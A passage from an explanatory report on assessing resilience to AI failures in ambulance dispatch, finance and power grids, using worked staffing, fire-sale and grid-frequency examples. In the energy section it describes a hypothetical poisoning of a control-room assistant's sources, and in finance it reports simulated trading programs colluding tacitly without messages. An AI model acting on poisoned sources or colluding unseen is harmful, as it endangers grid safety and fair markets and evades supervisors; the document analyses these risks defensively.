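For the third question, the assessor needs to know how much work arrives, how many people are there to do it and how fast each can work by hand. Suppose the tool stops on an evening with 100 calls an hour, when six staff are on duty and each can rank ten calls an hour. The number of callers waiting is then

(calls per hour − staff × calls each can rank per hour) × hours

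or (100 − 6 × 10) × 3 = 120 after three hours. About six of the 120 have life-threatening conditions, and nobody yet knows which six.

The six staff can answer 60 calls an hour between them, but people will keep ringing while they work through the 120 waiting calls. Even if demand falls back to the average of 42 calls an hour, the queue will shrink by only 18 calls an hour and take nearly seven hours to clear, compared with two hours if nobody else rang.

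Callers start waiting too long well before three hours have passed. After 12 minutes, 20 calls have arrived and staff have ranked 12, so a new caller has eight people ahead and waits eight minutes for someone to start on the call. That wait uses up the whole time limit before an ambulance sets off. On an average day, only 42 calls arrive an hour and six people can rank 60, so the same fallback works without a queue.

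Calling in off-duty staff may stop a backlog from growing without clearing it. Suppose four arrive after 45 minutes, when 30 callers are waiting. The ten people now working can rank 100 calls an hour, which matches the rate of incoming calls. The queue therefore stays at 30, and every new caller waits 18 minutes until the evening rush ends. Clearing the queue sooner would take two more people, and in a cloud outage the neighbouring regions would be looking for extra staff at the same time.

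A cheaper option is to screen every caller briefly and fully rank only the most worrying calls. Two of the six could spend one minute with each caller, asking only a few questions, such as whether the patient is breathing normally, has chest pain or is hard to wake. They could screen 120 calls an hour, more than the 100 that arrive. The other four could fully rank the 40 most worrying calls, and the remaining 60 callers would wait. This is a worse service than usual, and a one-minute screen will miss some emergencies, but it protects most of the people the time limit is meant for and needs no extra staff. The service would have to write the questions in advance and keep them on paper, or at least somewhere that doesn't depend on the same cloud provider.

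### How skill and spare capacity are lost

The figure of ten calls an hour assumes that staff are still in practice. If they have slowed to eight, the queue after three hours is 156 instead of 120, and they may also rank less accurately. Deskilling, in which people lose skills by working with AI, would therefore weaken any fallback that relies on them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, and its 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After introducing the AI, the centres randomly assigned patients to colonoscopies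 with or without it.

The researchers then compared only the colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. These doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI throughout, so if the drop reflects lost skill, occasional practice was not enough to prevent it.

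The main objection is that this was an observational comparison of two periods. Random assignment decided who got AI after its introduction, but not which patients were examined in the autumn and which in the winter. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and a change in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The mix matters because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They also told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour.

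A later trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The seven inexperienced doctors detected polyps in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The first and last figures don't differ significantly, so the trial showed neither lost skill nor lasting learning. The six experienced doctors didn't improve significantly even with AI, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

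The two studies don't establish that AI erodes skill, and neither followed doctors for the years that a control room might use its tool. But they give a manager a reason to keep measuring how well staff perform without AI. With little effort, the ambulance service could have each dispatcher rank a few dozen calls by hand every quarter and record their speed and accuracy.

Spare staff are likely to disappear even if people keep their skills. Suppose the ambulance service needed ten people on a busy evening before it bought the tool, and now needs only six. It pays the other four every month but needs them only during an outage. The more reliable the tool, the rarer the outages and the harder it is to justify keeping all four. Some leave and the service doesn't replace them. After a few years, it may also have given the remaining staff other duties, and its newest recruits will never have ranked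 calls by hand.

Direct evidence of this process is scarce, but the potential savings are large. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Sánchez. The trial did not report that anyone lost a job. If a screening programme reduced its reading staff in proportion, each remaining radiologist would have to read almost 80% more on the day the AI stopped, or women would wait longer for their results. The programme could keep some of the saving and some of the capacity, for example by moving radiologists to work that can be put off for a week if the AI stops.

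### How much capacity is enough

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues tried out on Australia, applies similar questions to whole countries. To vulnerability and coping capacity it adds a third category, adaptive capacity, which covers policies that reduce risk over the longer term, including those that permanently change how a system works. Nobody can measure the three directly, so the framework uses indicators, measurable quantities that stand in for them. Some of the Australian results were:

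| Category | Indicator | Result for Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5, against an average of 4.6 in OECD countries |
| Coping capacity | Medical supplies for emergencies | 61.1% on an international index, 15th in the world |
| Coping capacity | Hospitals that had recently trained for a chemical or biological attack | Two of the six in a Queensland survey |
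| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies meeting cybersecurity requirements | 15% in 2024 |

The second row shows why the lack of a baseline is a problem. Australia ranks 15th in the world, but this shows only that most countries have less, and Gandhi and colleagues also cite researchers who consider Australia's stockpiles of medical countermeasures generally too small. Some indicators are also only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The framework uses Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for its cybersecurity professionals, although many of those developers have presumably never dealt with a cyberattack.

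In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. They examined how much a company's choices strengthen or weaken the rest of society's ability to withstand a failure. Their version has 16 indicators, with four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. The vulnerability indicators include how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without approval. The adaptive capacity indicators include testing by outsiders and public reporting of incidents.

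The four coping indicators translate directly into questions for the ambulance services' suppliers:

- Can somebody halt the AI at once?
- Does it keep a record of what it did that people can review?
- Which decisions must go to a person?
- Who repairs the harm, or compensates for it, after an error?

Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They found plenty about record-keeping, testing and control over what each agent may access. They found no commitment to an emergency shutdown, although Microsoft describes checks that can block an agent's risky actions as it works. "Remediation" generally meant fixing security problems rather than compensating people an agent had harmed. Coverage was weakest where a commitment would conflict with Microsoft's commercial interests.

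The exercise shows only what Microsoft has published. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft may have safeguards it hasn't published, and that they couldn't verify the ones it describes. No one has yet shown that companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. Simons and colleagues suggest scoring companies by the percentage of recommended measures they cover, but this would have the same gap as the Australian trial, because nobody knows what percentage is sufficient.

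A single service can go further by working backwards from a loss it has decided to prevent. For example, if it wants no life-threatening call to wait more than eight minutes during a three-hour outage on a busy evening, it can use the staffing calculation to find the capacity it needs. The results below are invented.

| What to measure | Result | What would be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the evening shift can screen or rank by hand each hour | 60 | 100 from the first few minutes |
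| Staff on shift who have ranked calls by hand in the past three months | Two of six | Six of six |
| Calls an hour at which the recheck falls behind | 67 | More than 100 |

On these figures, the service fails all three tests, and the one-minute screen would fix only the first failure. The service needs regular practice and a second person to reread calls on busy evenings to pass the other two.

The calculation cannot determine how long an outage to prepare for. The AWS disruption in October 2025 lasted 14.5 hours, longer than most people can safely work, so preparing for another like it would require a relief shift that can also rank by hand. Whoever is responsible for the ambulance service's budget and response times has to decide whether that is worth the money.

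## An assessment for finance

In finance, a serious failure can happen without any firm making a mistake. Many firms hold the same assets, buy them partly with borrowed money and keep to similar risk limits. When prices fall, each firm prudently sells a little. Their combined sales push prices down further, which forces all of them to sell again. If AI systems decide the sales, each one can pass its own tests and still contribute to the fall. An assessor therefore needs to know how many firms would react in the same way, which no firm can learn by testing its own system.

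### How prudent selling feeds on itself

Suppose ten funds each own £10 billion of the same shares, which they bought with £2 billion of their own money and £8 billion of debt. Each has a limit: its shares may be worth no more than five times its own money. (All the figures for these funds are illustrative.)

1. Bad news lowers the share price by 1%. Each fund's shares are now worth £9.9 billion. Its debt hasn't changed, so its own money has shrunk to £1.9 billion.
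2. The limit now allows each fund only £9.5 billion of shares, so each sells £0.4 billion and repays some debt.
3. The ten funds have sold £4 billion between them. If every £1 billion of hurried sales lowers the price by 0.2%, the price falls another 0.8%.
4. That fall cuts each fund's own money to about £1.82 billion. Each has to sell another £0.3 billion, and the price falls another 0.6%.
5. Later rounds take off 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and so on, until the selling fades out.

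The result depends heavily on how many funds follow the rule.

| Funds that sell under the same limit | Total fall in price | Share of its own money each fund loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 18% |

With ten funds instead of five, the fall beyond the original 1% is more than four times as large. The result also depends on the assumption that each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.2%. That effect will be smaller if buyers with spare cash step in and larger if they hold back.

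The shared limit is a common cause of failure, and the falling price then spreads the damage as a cascade. Unlike the cascade of overflow calls between ambulance regions, this one needs no direct link, because a falling price affects everyone who owns the shares, including firms that use no AI.

AI could strengthen the loop by leading more firms to follow similar rules, or by speeding up the sales so that buyers have less time to step in. But *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, lists better decision-making and risk management among AI's potential benefits. In the example, though, each fund managed its own risk as it should, and the damage came from ten funds doing so at once.

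### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, long before modern AI, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. It begins with a large investor who used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

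High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The rise in trading volume made the selling program speed up, although few buyers were keeping the contracts. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while the same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand.

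An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and the futures price began to recover. By then many firms had stopped trading individual shares, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

People still dispute how much blame the one large sale deserves. American prosecutors later charged a British trader whose deceptive orders, they said, had contributed to the crash. But the regulators' account shows how programs that work as designed can trigger one another's trades. Trading volume linked the programs here, because the selling program used it as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. The five-second pause helped by breaking that link, and no one had to work out first which program was at fault.

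### AI investors in a simulated fund

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested how two kinds of AI behaved in a simulated run on an investment fund.

Fifty investors each hold one share in the fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it (take their money out) or stay. Redeeming pays 1 straight away. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out, and each withdrawal leaves less for those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

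(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy.

Suppose θ is 0.6. An investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody leaves, which is more than the 1 from redeeming. If the other 29 all leave, staying pays about 0.79. The break-even point is 20 departures, so the right choice depends on what the investor expects others to do. In theory, everyone should leave when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77. Between those values, both "all leave" and "all stay" are stable outcomes.

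Two groups of AI investors played the game separately. One used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. The other used a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received a description of the game and reasoned about it in words.

| Conditions | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All see the same θ, and the return is certain | All leave below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Follow the theory below 0.5 and above 0.77, but split in between |
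| The fund may default, but the average return is the same | Nearly all leave until θ reaches about 0.85 | Hardly change |
| Each sees a slightly different estimate of θ | Leave more often than theory predicts if the estimates are rough | Closely follow the single cut-off that theory predicts |

The second row is the most worrying. In that version, the fund pays 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average return is the same as before. Investors who care only about averages should not change their behaviour, but the Q-learning investors withdrew from a healthy fund.

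The reason lies in how they learn. After each round in which an investor stays, the program updates its estimate of what staying is worth:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payment

When θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Each default multiplies the program's estimate of that payoff by 0.9, so five in a row reduce it from 1.6 to about 0.94. That is less than the 1 that redeeming reliably pays, so the program now redeems. It then stops receiving the payments that would have corrected its estimate, except when it stays at random, which it does less often as training goes on. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Each investor who leaves also reduces the payment to those who stay, which lowers their estimates as well.

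Anand and colleagues tested this explanation by making defaults milder. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, they stopped fleeing at a point about 0.2 lower, below 0.77. Slower learning delayed the flight but didn't remove its cause. These settings would matter in a real assessment, because a supervisor who knew only that a firm used Q-learning would not know how readily its program might sell after a run of losses.

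The language models had a different problem in that identical runs disagreed. Each of the 30 investors was a separate run of the same model, with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. But at θ = 0.55, some runs predicted that the others would stay, some that the others would leave, and some that both were equally likely. The instructions favoured none of these predictions, so tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to change the answer. When each investor received its own rough estimate of θ, every run predicted that the others would leave below some cut-off, and the disagreement disappeared.

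The wording of the prompt also affected redemptions. Fewer investors redeemed when it described only actions A and B, without mentioning funds or money. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial language triggers caution that the model learned in training, but they didn't test this.

A list of AI suppliers may be a poor guide for an assessor trying to predict which firms will sell at the same time. Thirty runs of one language model behaved differently from one another, while 30 Q-learning programs that each learned from their own results ended up doing the same thing. Anand and colleagues therefore want regulators to collect data on the type of AI each firm uses and how the firm trained it.

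The game leaves out much of a real market. It has one fund and no market price, so withdrawals can't force sales that hurt other funds, as they do in the ten-fund example. It doesn't mix the two kinds of AI, or AI with people, and the language models never learn from earlier rounds. The group chose Q-learning, a simple method, partly because its results are easy to interpret. Trading firms keep their own designs secret, so it is unclear how closely they resemble it. The comparison is with economic theory rather than with human investors, who also run from sound funds. The experiment therefore identifies a mechanism to look for but doesn't estimate how often it would cause a run.

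*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account by the same group for general readers, suggests circuit breakers. These halt trading automatically when prices move too far, much like the five-second pause of 2010.

### Collusion, herding and evidence from real markets

Trading programs can also coordinate to their own benefit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated well-informed traders that use reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. The traders sustained higher profits than competition would allow, without any agreement, communication or intent to collude. This made prices less informative for everyone else.

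Dou and colleagues found two routes to that result. In some markets the programs adopted price-trigger strategies, in which each trades cautiously as long as price movements suggest that the others are too. In other markets the cause was biased learning, in which the programs discarded some strategies too readily. This bias resembles the hot stove effect, but the programs gained from their mistake, whereas the fund investors lost. A supervisor who searched traders' messages for collusion would find no evidence of it in either case.

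Some evidence, however, suggests that language models follow the crowd less than people do. Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025). The models relied more on their own information than the human participants had, but they could still be led to herd by explicit instructions to maximise profit. A firm would probably give its trading system such an instruction, so the result is only partly reassuring.

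There is less evidence from actual trading. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) says there is still little empirical evidence that AI makes market prices move together. One promising approach is to examine trading when an AI service is interrupted. The board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors already rely on ChatGPT when they trade, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them all trade in the same direction.

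### Mapping the suppliers

Britain has some of the best public data on shared suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, published their fourth survey of AI in financial services on 26 October 2026. The table compares it with the previous two surveys. The 2026 figures come from *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

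| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses or systems that third parties supply | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the three most-used model providers | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the participating firms and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024. Only 105 of the 196 firms that responded in 2026 completed the full survey, which is the basis for most of the detailed findings. The results describe those firms, not the whole sector.

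Firms rely most on outside suppliers for the systems whose failure would do the most harm. In 2026, these suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had reported that a third of all uses were third-party, and according to the Financial Stability Board, firms then rated only about 16% of those third-party uses as highly material.

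The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported in 2026. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a provider.

These figures are better evidence of the risk of shared outages than of the risk of joint selling. In the full survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. If two banks use the same model to write software, an outage could affect both without leading either to sell shares. To estimate the risk of joint selling, a supervisor would need to know which firms let the same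 model, or the same risk limit, determine what they trade.

Firm size also matters. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all reported systems and 62% of the highly material ones, so simply counting firms would be misleading. One large bank's dependence on a provider could matter more than that of 50 small brokers.

The European Union collects its data through a legal requirement instead of a voluntary survey. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. The register must identify which services support critical or important functions and, for those services, record the subcontractors and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see when many firms rely on the same supplier, which no single bank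 can see on its own.

They also use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole sector. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the data company Bloomberg. European supervisors can inspect these companies and issue recommendations to them. None of the 19 mainly developed AI models, although banks can use many such models through the cloud companies on the list.

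A register of contracts can still miss a shared model because, as the Financial Stability Board notes, firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract. A bank can download an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters the developer has published) and run it on its own computers. That protects the bank if the developer goes out of business or its servers fail. But if 20 banks download the same model, no list of suppliers will show that the banks may all make the same errors.

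### What financial authorities can and cannot measure

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025. It received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected some data on how firms use AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. The board's October 2025 report therefore proposed indicators that authorities could use. The main ones for suppliers and market behaviour are below.

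| Question | Possible indicator | Why it is hard to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much do firms depend on outside suppliers? | Share of AI applications that third parties provide | Firms disagree about whether a vendor's model that they have modified counts as their own |
| Which services are critical? | Registers of critical AI services and their providers | The answer usually rests on each firm's own judgement |
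| Could firms switch? | Cost, performance and time needed to change provider | Few authorities have studied this in depth |
| Might firms act alike? | Number of firms that use each common model or dataset | A shared model doesn't always lead to the same action |
| Does AI affect prices? | Statistical links between AI use and price movements | Many other things move prices at the same time |

The first three indicators concern third-party dependence, where authorities have made the most progress because they already supervised outsourcing. But the chain of suppliers is long, and a bank that has never bought an AI chip may still depend on the chip-maker through its cloud provider. Some technology companies now sell chips, cloud services and models together, so a bank that appears to have three suppliers may have only one. Many AI companies also fall outside financial regulation, and supervisors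 usually have to learn about them from the banks that use them.

Market correlations are even harder to measure. The Financial Stability Board says direct measures, such as a test of how different firms' AI models interact or the results of a suitable stress test, don't exist yet, so the last two rows of the table are only proxies. A third proxy is how much autonomy firms give AI in trading and lending, since having a person approve each sale could at least slow the loop.

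A statistical link between AI use and selling may mislead. Suppose firms with AI trading systems sell more than others during a bad week. The AI may have caused the extra selling, but firms that were already quick to sell may have been the first to buy AI, or both groups may have reacted sensibly to the same news. To tell these explanations apart, supervisors would need to know exactly when each firm switched its system on and what it used before, and most don't have that information.

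Infrequent data collection is another weakness. Fewer than half the authorities collected their data every year, and none collected it more often. A model can change overnight, and the Flash Crash was over in less than an hour. Annual surveys can show where to look for a problem, but they are too infrequent to detect one in time to stop it.

### The authorities' concerns in 2026

So far, the Bank of England's official warnings have focused more on cyberattacks and operational failures than on AI traders. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, said that rapid advances in the most capable AI had increased risks to cyber and operational resilience. It also reported that hedge funds had borrowed significantly more to invest in shares, and that a narrow group of AI-related companies had driven part of the rise in share prices.

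Those two findings matter for the selling loop even if no trader uses AI. In the ten-fund example, borrowing turned a 1% fall in price into a 5% loss of each fund's own money. If many funds have borrowed to buy the same AI-related shares, disappointing news about those companies could start the loop. An assessor who looked only at AI tools inside banks would miss this exposure.

The Bank has also convened an AI Consortium of industry members, who have discussed how AI might change the way trouble spreads. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' worries that vendors often change their products at short notice, which could affect many firms at once. Members also noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures among firms even when their AI models differ. By June, according to the minutes of the next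 meeting, one group was working on a list of ways firms might respond to AI-accelerated contagion. The minutes record the views of unnamed members, not findings.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The survey and the consortium support her position, since both are active attempts to learn what firms are doing. But the published survey results measure who supplies the AI and don't show what firms would do with it in a falling market.

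An ECB paper of 18 November 2026 found that firms can share risks through a common AI provider even when they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Banks can also be exposed by lending to companies whose business is changing because of AI. The paper called for better data, stronger oversight of critical providers and changes to market safeguards.

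### What a bank's own model validation would have missed

Banks already have specialists who validate a model before anyone relies on it. Suppose a bank runs one of the ten funds, and its validators examine the program that decides when to sell. They check that it values the shares correctly and sells when the fund reaches its limit, and they test it on ten years of past prices. They also allow for the effect of the fund's own sales on the market, and report that a 1% fall in the share price would cost the fund about 5% of its own money.

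All of that would be correct for a fund that sells alone. With nine other funds under the same limit, the loss is 18%. Past prices would not reveal this risk if the other nine adopted the limit only last year. Past prices have another weakness if the program learns by trial and error, because they can't react to what it does. In the simulated fund, by contrast, each departure made staying less attractive to the rest.

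If the vendor changes how the program measures risk, all ten funds could start selling earlier than before, and on the same morning, while each bank's validation report still describes the old version.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from firms said traditional validation, which concentrates on how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of how whole AI systems behave. That would help a bank find faults in how its own models work together, but the test would still leave out the other nine funds.

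A bank can do part of the missing work alone. It can ask the vendor how many clients use the same limit, and repeat the validation assuming that five or ten of them sell at the same time. It will have to guess the number of funds and the size of their holdings, since competitors won't disclose either. A supervisor could avoid the guesswork by asking every fund how much it would sell after a 1% fall. In this example each would answer £0.4 billion, and the supervisor could send the £4 billion total to all ten banks without revealing any fund's position.

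## An assessment for energy

A power grid has almost no room for delay, because supply must match demand from one second to the next. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and when supply exceeds demand, it rises. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz) and starts cutting customers off when the frequency falls by between two and three percent. Several hundred thousand batteries that switch on at the same moment can cause a blackout, even if each does what its owner wants and would be harmless alone.

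### 400,000 batteries and one price forecast

Suppose 400,000 British homes each have a 5-kilowatt battery, and all the batteries follow the same electricity-price forecast. (The grid limits below are real.) The forecast correctly shows the cheapest period starting at 2 a.m., so every battery starts charging then. Demand jumps by 400,000 × 5 kW, or 2,000 megawatts (MW). For the rest of the grid, this is much like losing 2,000 MW of power stations.

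Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) does not plan for a sudden loss that large. Its rulebook, the *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026), sets the limit at 1,800 MW. On most days the largest possible loss is smaller. NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026) for 23 June put it at 1,500 MW of generation or 560 MW of demand.

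| Sudden change | Size | 5 kW batteries needed to match it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest loss of supply in the British standard | 1,800 MW | 360,000 |
| Largest single loss of generation on 23 June 2026 | 1,500 MW | 300,000 |
| Largest single loss of demand on 23 June 2026 | 560 MW | 112,000 |

The last row matters when the cheap period ends and the batteries all stop charging, which leaves the grid with 2,000 MW too much power. A surplus is usually easier to handle than a shortage, because some power stations automatically cut their output when the frequency rises. But this surplus is more than three times the largest loss of demand listed for that day.

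How fast the frequency changes depends on inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machinery. In hertz per second, the initial rate is

50 × imbalance / (2 × inertia)

with the imbalance in gigawatts and the inertia in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) proposed letting inertia fall as low as 102 GVA·s, in two stages. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), the energy regulator's page on the proposal, records its approval in May 2026. At that level, a 2,000 MW jump in demand would lower the frequency by about 0.49 Hz a second. If nothing responded, it would reach 48.8 Hz in about two and a half seconds, and relays would begin disconnecting customers. Fast reserves would respond, but NESO calculates that a loss of 2,000 MW or more could still take the frequency that low.

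The batteries would not all switch at the same instant, because their clocks and internet connections differ. It is also easy to spread out the switching deliberately. If each battery waited a random time of up to ten minutes, demand would rise by about 3 MW a second, which would give other power stations time to increase their output. Energy UK (2024), the industry's trade body, called for more work on such a "random offset" to reduce the risk of large synchronised changes.

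A surge at 2 a.m. every night would also be manageable, because NESO could prepare for it. But software that follows a forecast may move the surge from 2 a.m. on Monday to 3.30 a.m. on Tuesday without notifying NESO.

*Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs* (Samende et al., 2025) uses the term "herding effect" to describe independent car chargers responding to similar tariffs and creating new peaks in demand. It notes that earlier warnings were largely theoretical. In June 2026 NESO (2026) reported increasing "unexpected MW movements" that were pushing the frequency outside its normal operating range, and bought another 200 to 400 MW of fast reserves. NESO was still investigating the cause, so its report isn't evidence that home devices or AI were responsible.

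### How much failure the grid can absorb

The energy sector has an explicit decision about how much protection is enough, which Gandhi and colleagues could not find for Australia's resilience. NESO compared the cost of extra reserves with the risk they would remove. Holding another 200 MW costs about £3.2 million a year and means that grid frequency is expected to fall to 49.2 Hz once in 23 years instead of once in 7. With those reserves, NESO expects a fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years. Automatic disconnection has happened twice since privatisation in 1990, in May 2008 and August 2019.

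An assessor should check what such an estimate includes. NESO's review of events from 2019 to 2024 led it to raise its estimate of how often the larger simultaneous losses happen, from once in 20 years to about once in 16 months. The model has no separate category for home devices that react to one price. NESO acknowledges that new risks are hard to include without data and suggests preventing them by other means, such as checking that equipment complies with the rules. An assessor therefore can't use the once-in-30-years figure to show that a fleet of batteries is safe.

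### Forecasting, advice and automatic control

AI does three kinds of work in electricity, and they differ most in how long people have to correct a mistake.

| Role | What depends on it | Time to correct an error | Backstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | How many power stations are ready to run | Hours, sometimes minutes | Reserve power stations, trade with neighbours, newer forecasts |
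| Advising control rooms | Which lines operators switch and which faults they investigate first | Minutes | The operators' own judgement, and protection equipment that works without the AI |
| Controlling devices automatically | The balance from second to second | Seconds | Fast reserves, then automatic disconnection of customers |

Forecasting is an established use of AI in the power grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists it among the applications of machine learning in grid operations and planning. Operators use forecasts to decide how much generation to have ready, so a large error can leave them short of power, whether the forecast came from AI or an older method.

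Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the operator, describes the use of a backstop in Britain on 23 June. Demand ran above the day-ahead forecast from 8 a.m., by more than 1,500 MW in the late afternoon. Between 18:30 and 20:30 the frequency repeatedly dropped below 49.8 Hz, until NESO stabilised it by cutting exports to the Netherlands and France. The post does not attribute the event to AI.

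Watt-Logic compares the forecast error with the reserve held against the loss of a large power station, and finds that the error was bigger. The comparison is rough, as Watt-Logic partly concedes. A forecast error can build up over hours, and NESO revises its forecasts during the day without publishing them. An assessor can learn more from the neighbours' role as a backstop. Watt-Logic warns that they could cut their own exports in the same way in winter, when Britain expects to rely on imports.

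AI that advises control rooms is less established. ERCOT's paper describes machine-learning tools that can give operators real-time recommendations, and NREL, a US national laboratory, has worked on eGridGPT, a generative model for the electric grid. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers trials at the largest US grid operator, found enormous potential but warned that it would take time to realise. None of this shows how often operators now act on an AI's advice during an emergency.

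Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO describe a hypothetical case in which such advice goes wrong. A transmission operator buys an assistant that helps staff diagnose faults and plan maintenance. It draws on engineering manuals, incident records, notes about the network and advisories from suppliers. An attacker corrupts one of those sources. During a stressful shift, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with procedure, and a tired staff member accepts it. The switching puts more strain on neighbouring parts of the system. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, so staff take longer to find the cause, and it may be unclear whether the transmission operator or the vendor should deal with it.

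The model in this scenario could pass any test of summarisation, because it summarises the corrupted document faithfully. The human check is also weaker than it looks, because an operator who consults the manual that the assistant read will find the same error there. The control room needs at least one check that doesn't use those documents, such as a simulation of the proposed switching that runs on live measurements. Thapa and colleagues also recommend limiting what the assistant may do and tracking where its information comes from.

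Automatic control leaves no time for that kind of check. NESO's *Millions of British households and businesses free to reap rewards* announced that ordinary car chargers, heat pumps and batteries could join one of its markets without specialist meters. Many of these devices follow simple rules that no engineer would call AI, but they pose the same problem if they all respond alike. A company that controls a large fleet adds another common cause of failure, because one faulty command could reach every device. DESNZ, the British energy ministry, acknowledged that these companies had not been regulated for cyber security and resilience, and has drawn up a security profile for the largest.

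In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, a cascade took the grid from its first large losses of generation to total collapse in roughly half a minute. An operator who needed one minute to read an AI's recommendation and another to approve it could not have acted before the collapse.

### The data centres that left the grid together

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of their demand disappeared from the grid almost at once. AI did not cause the drop, but the event shows that many independent owners can act together without knowing it.

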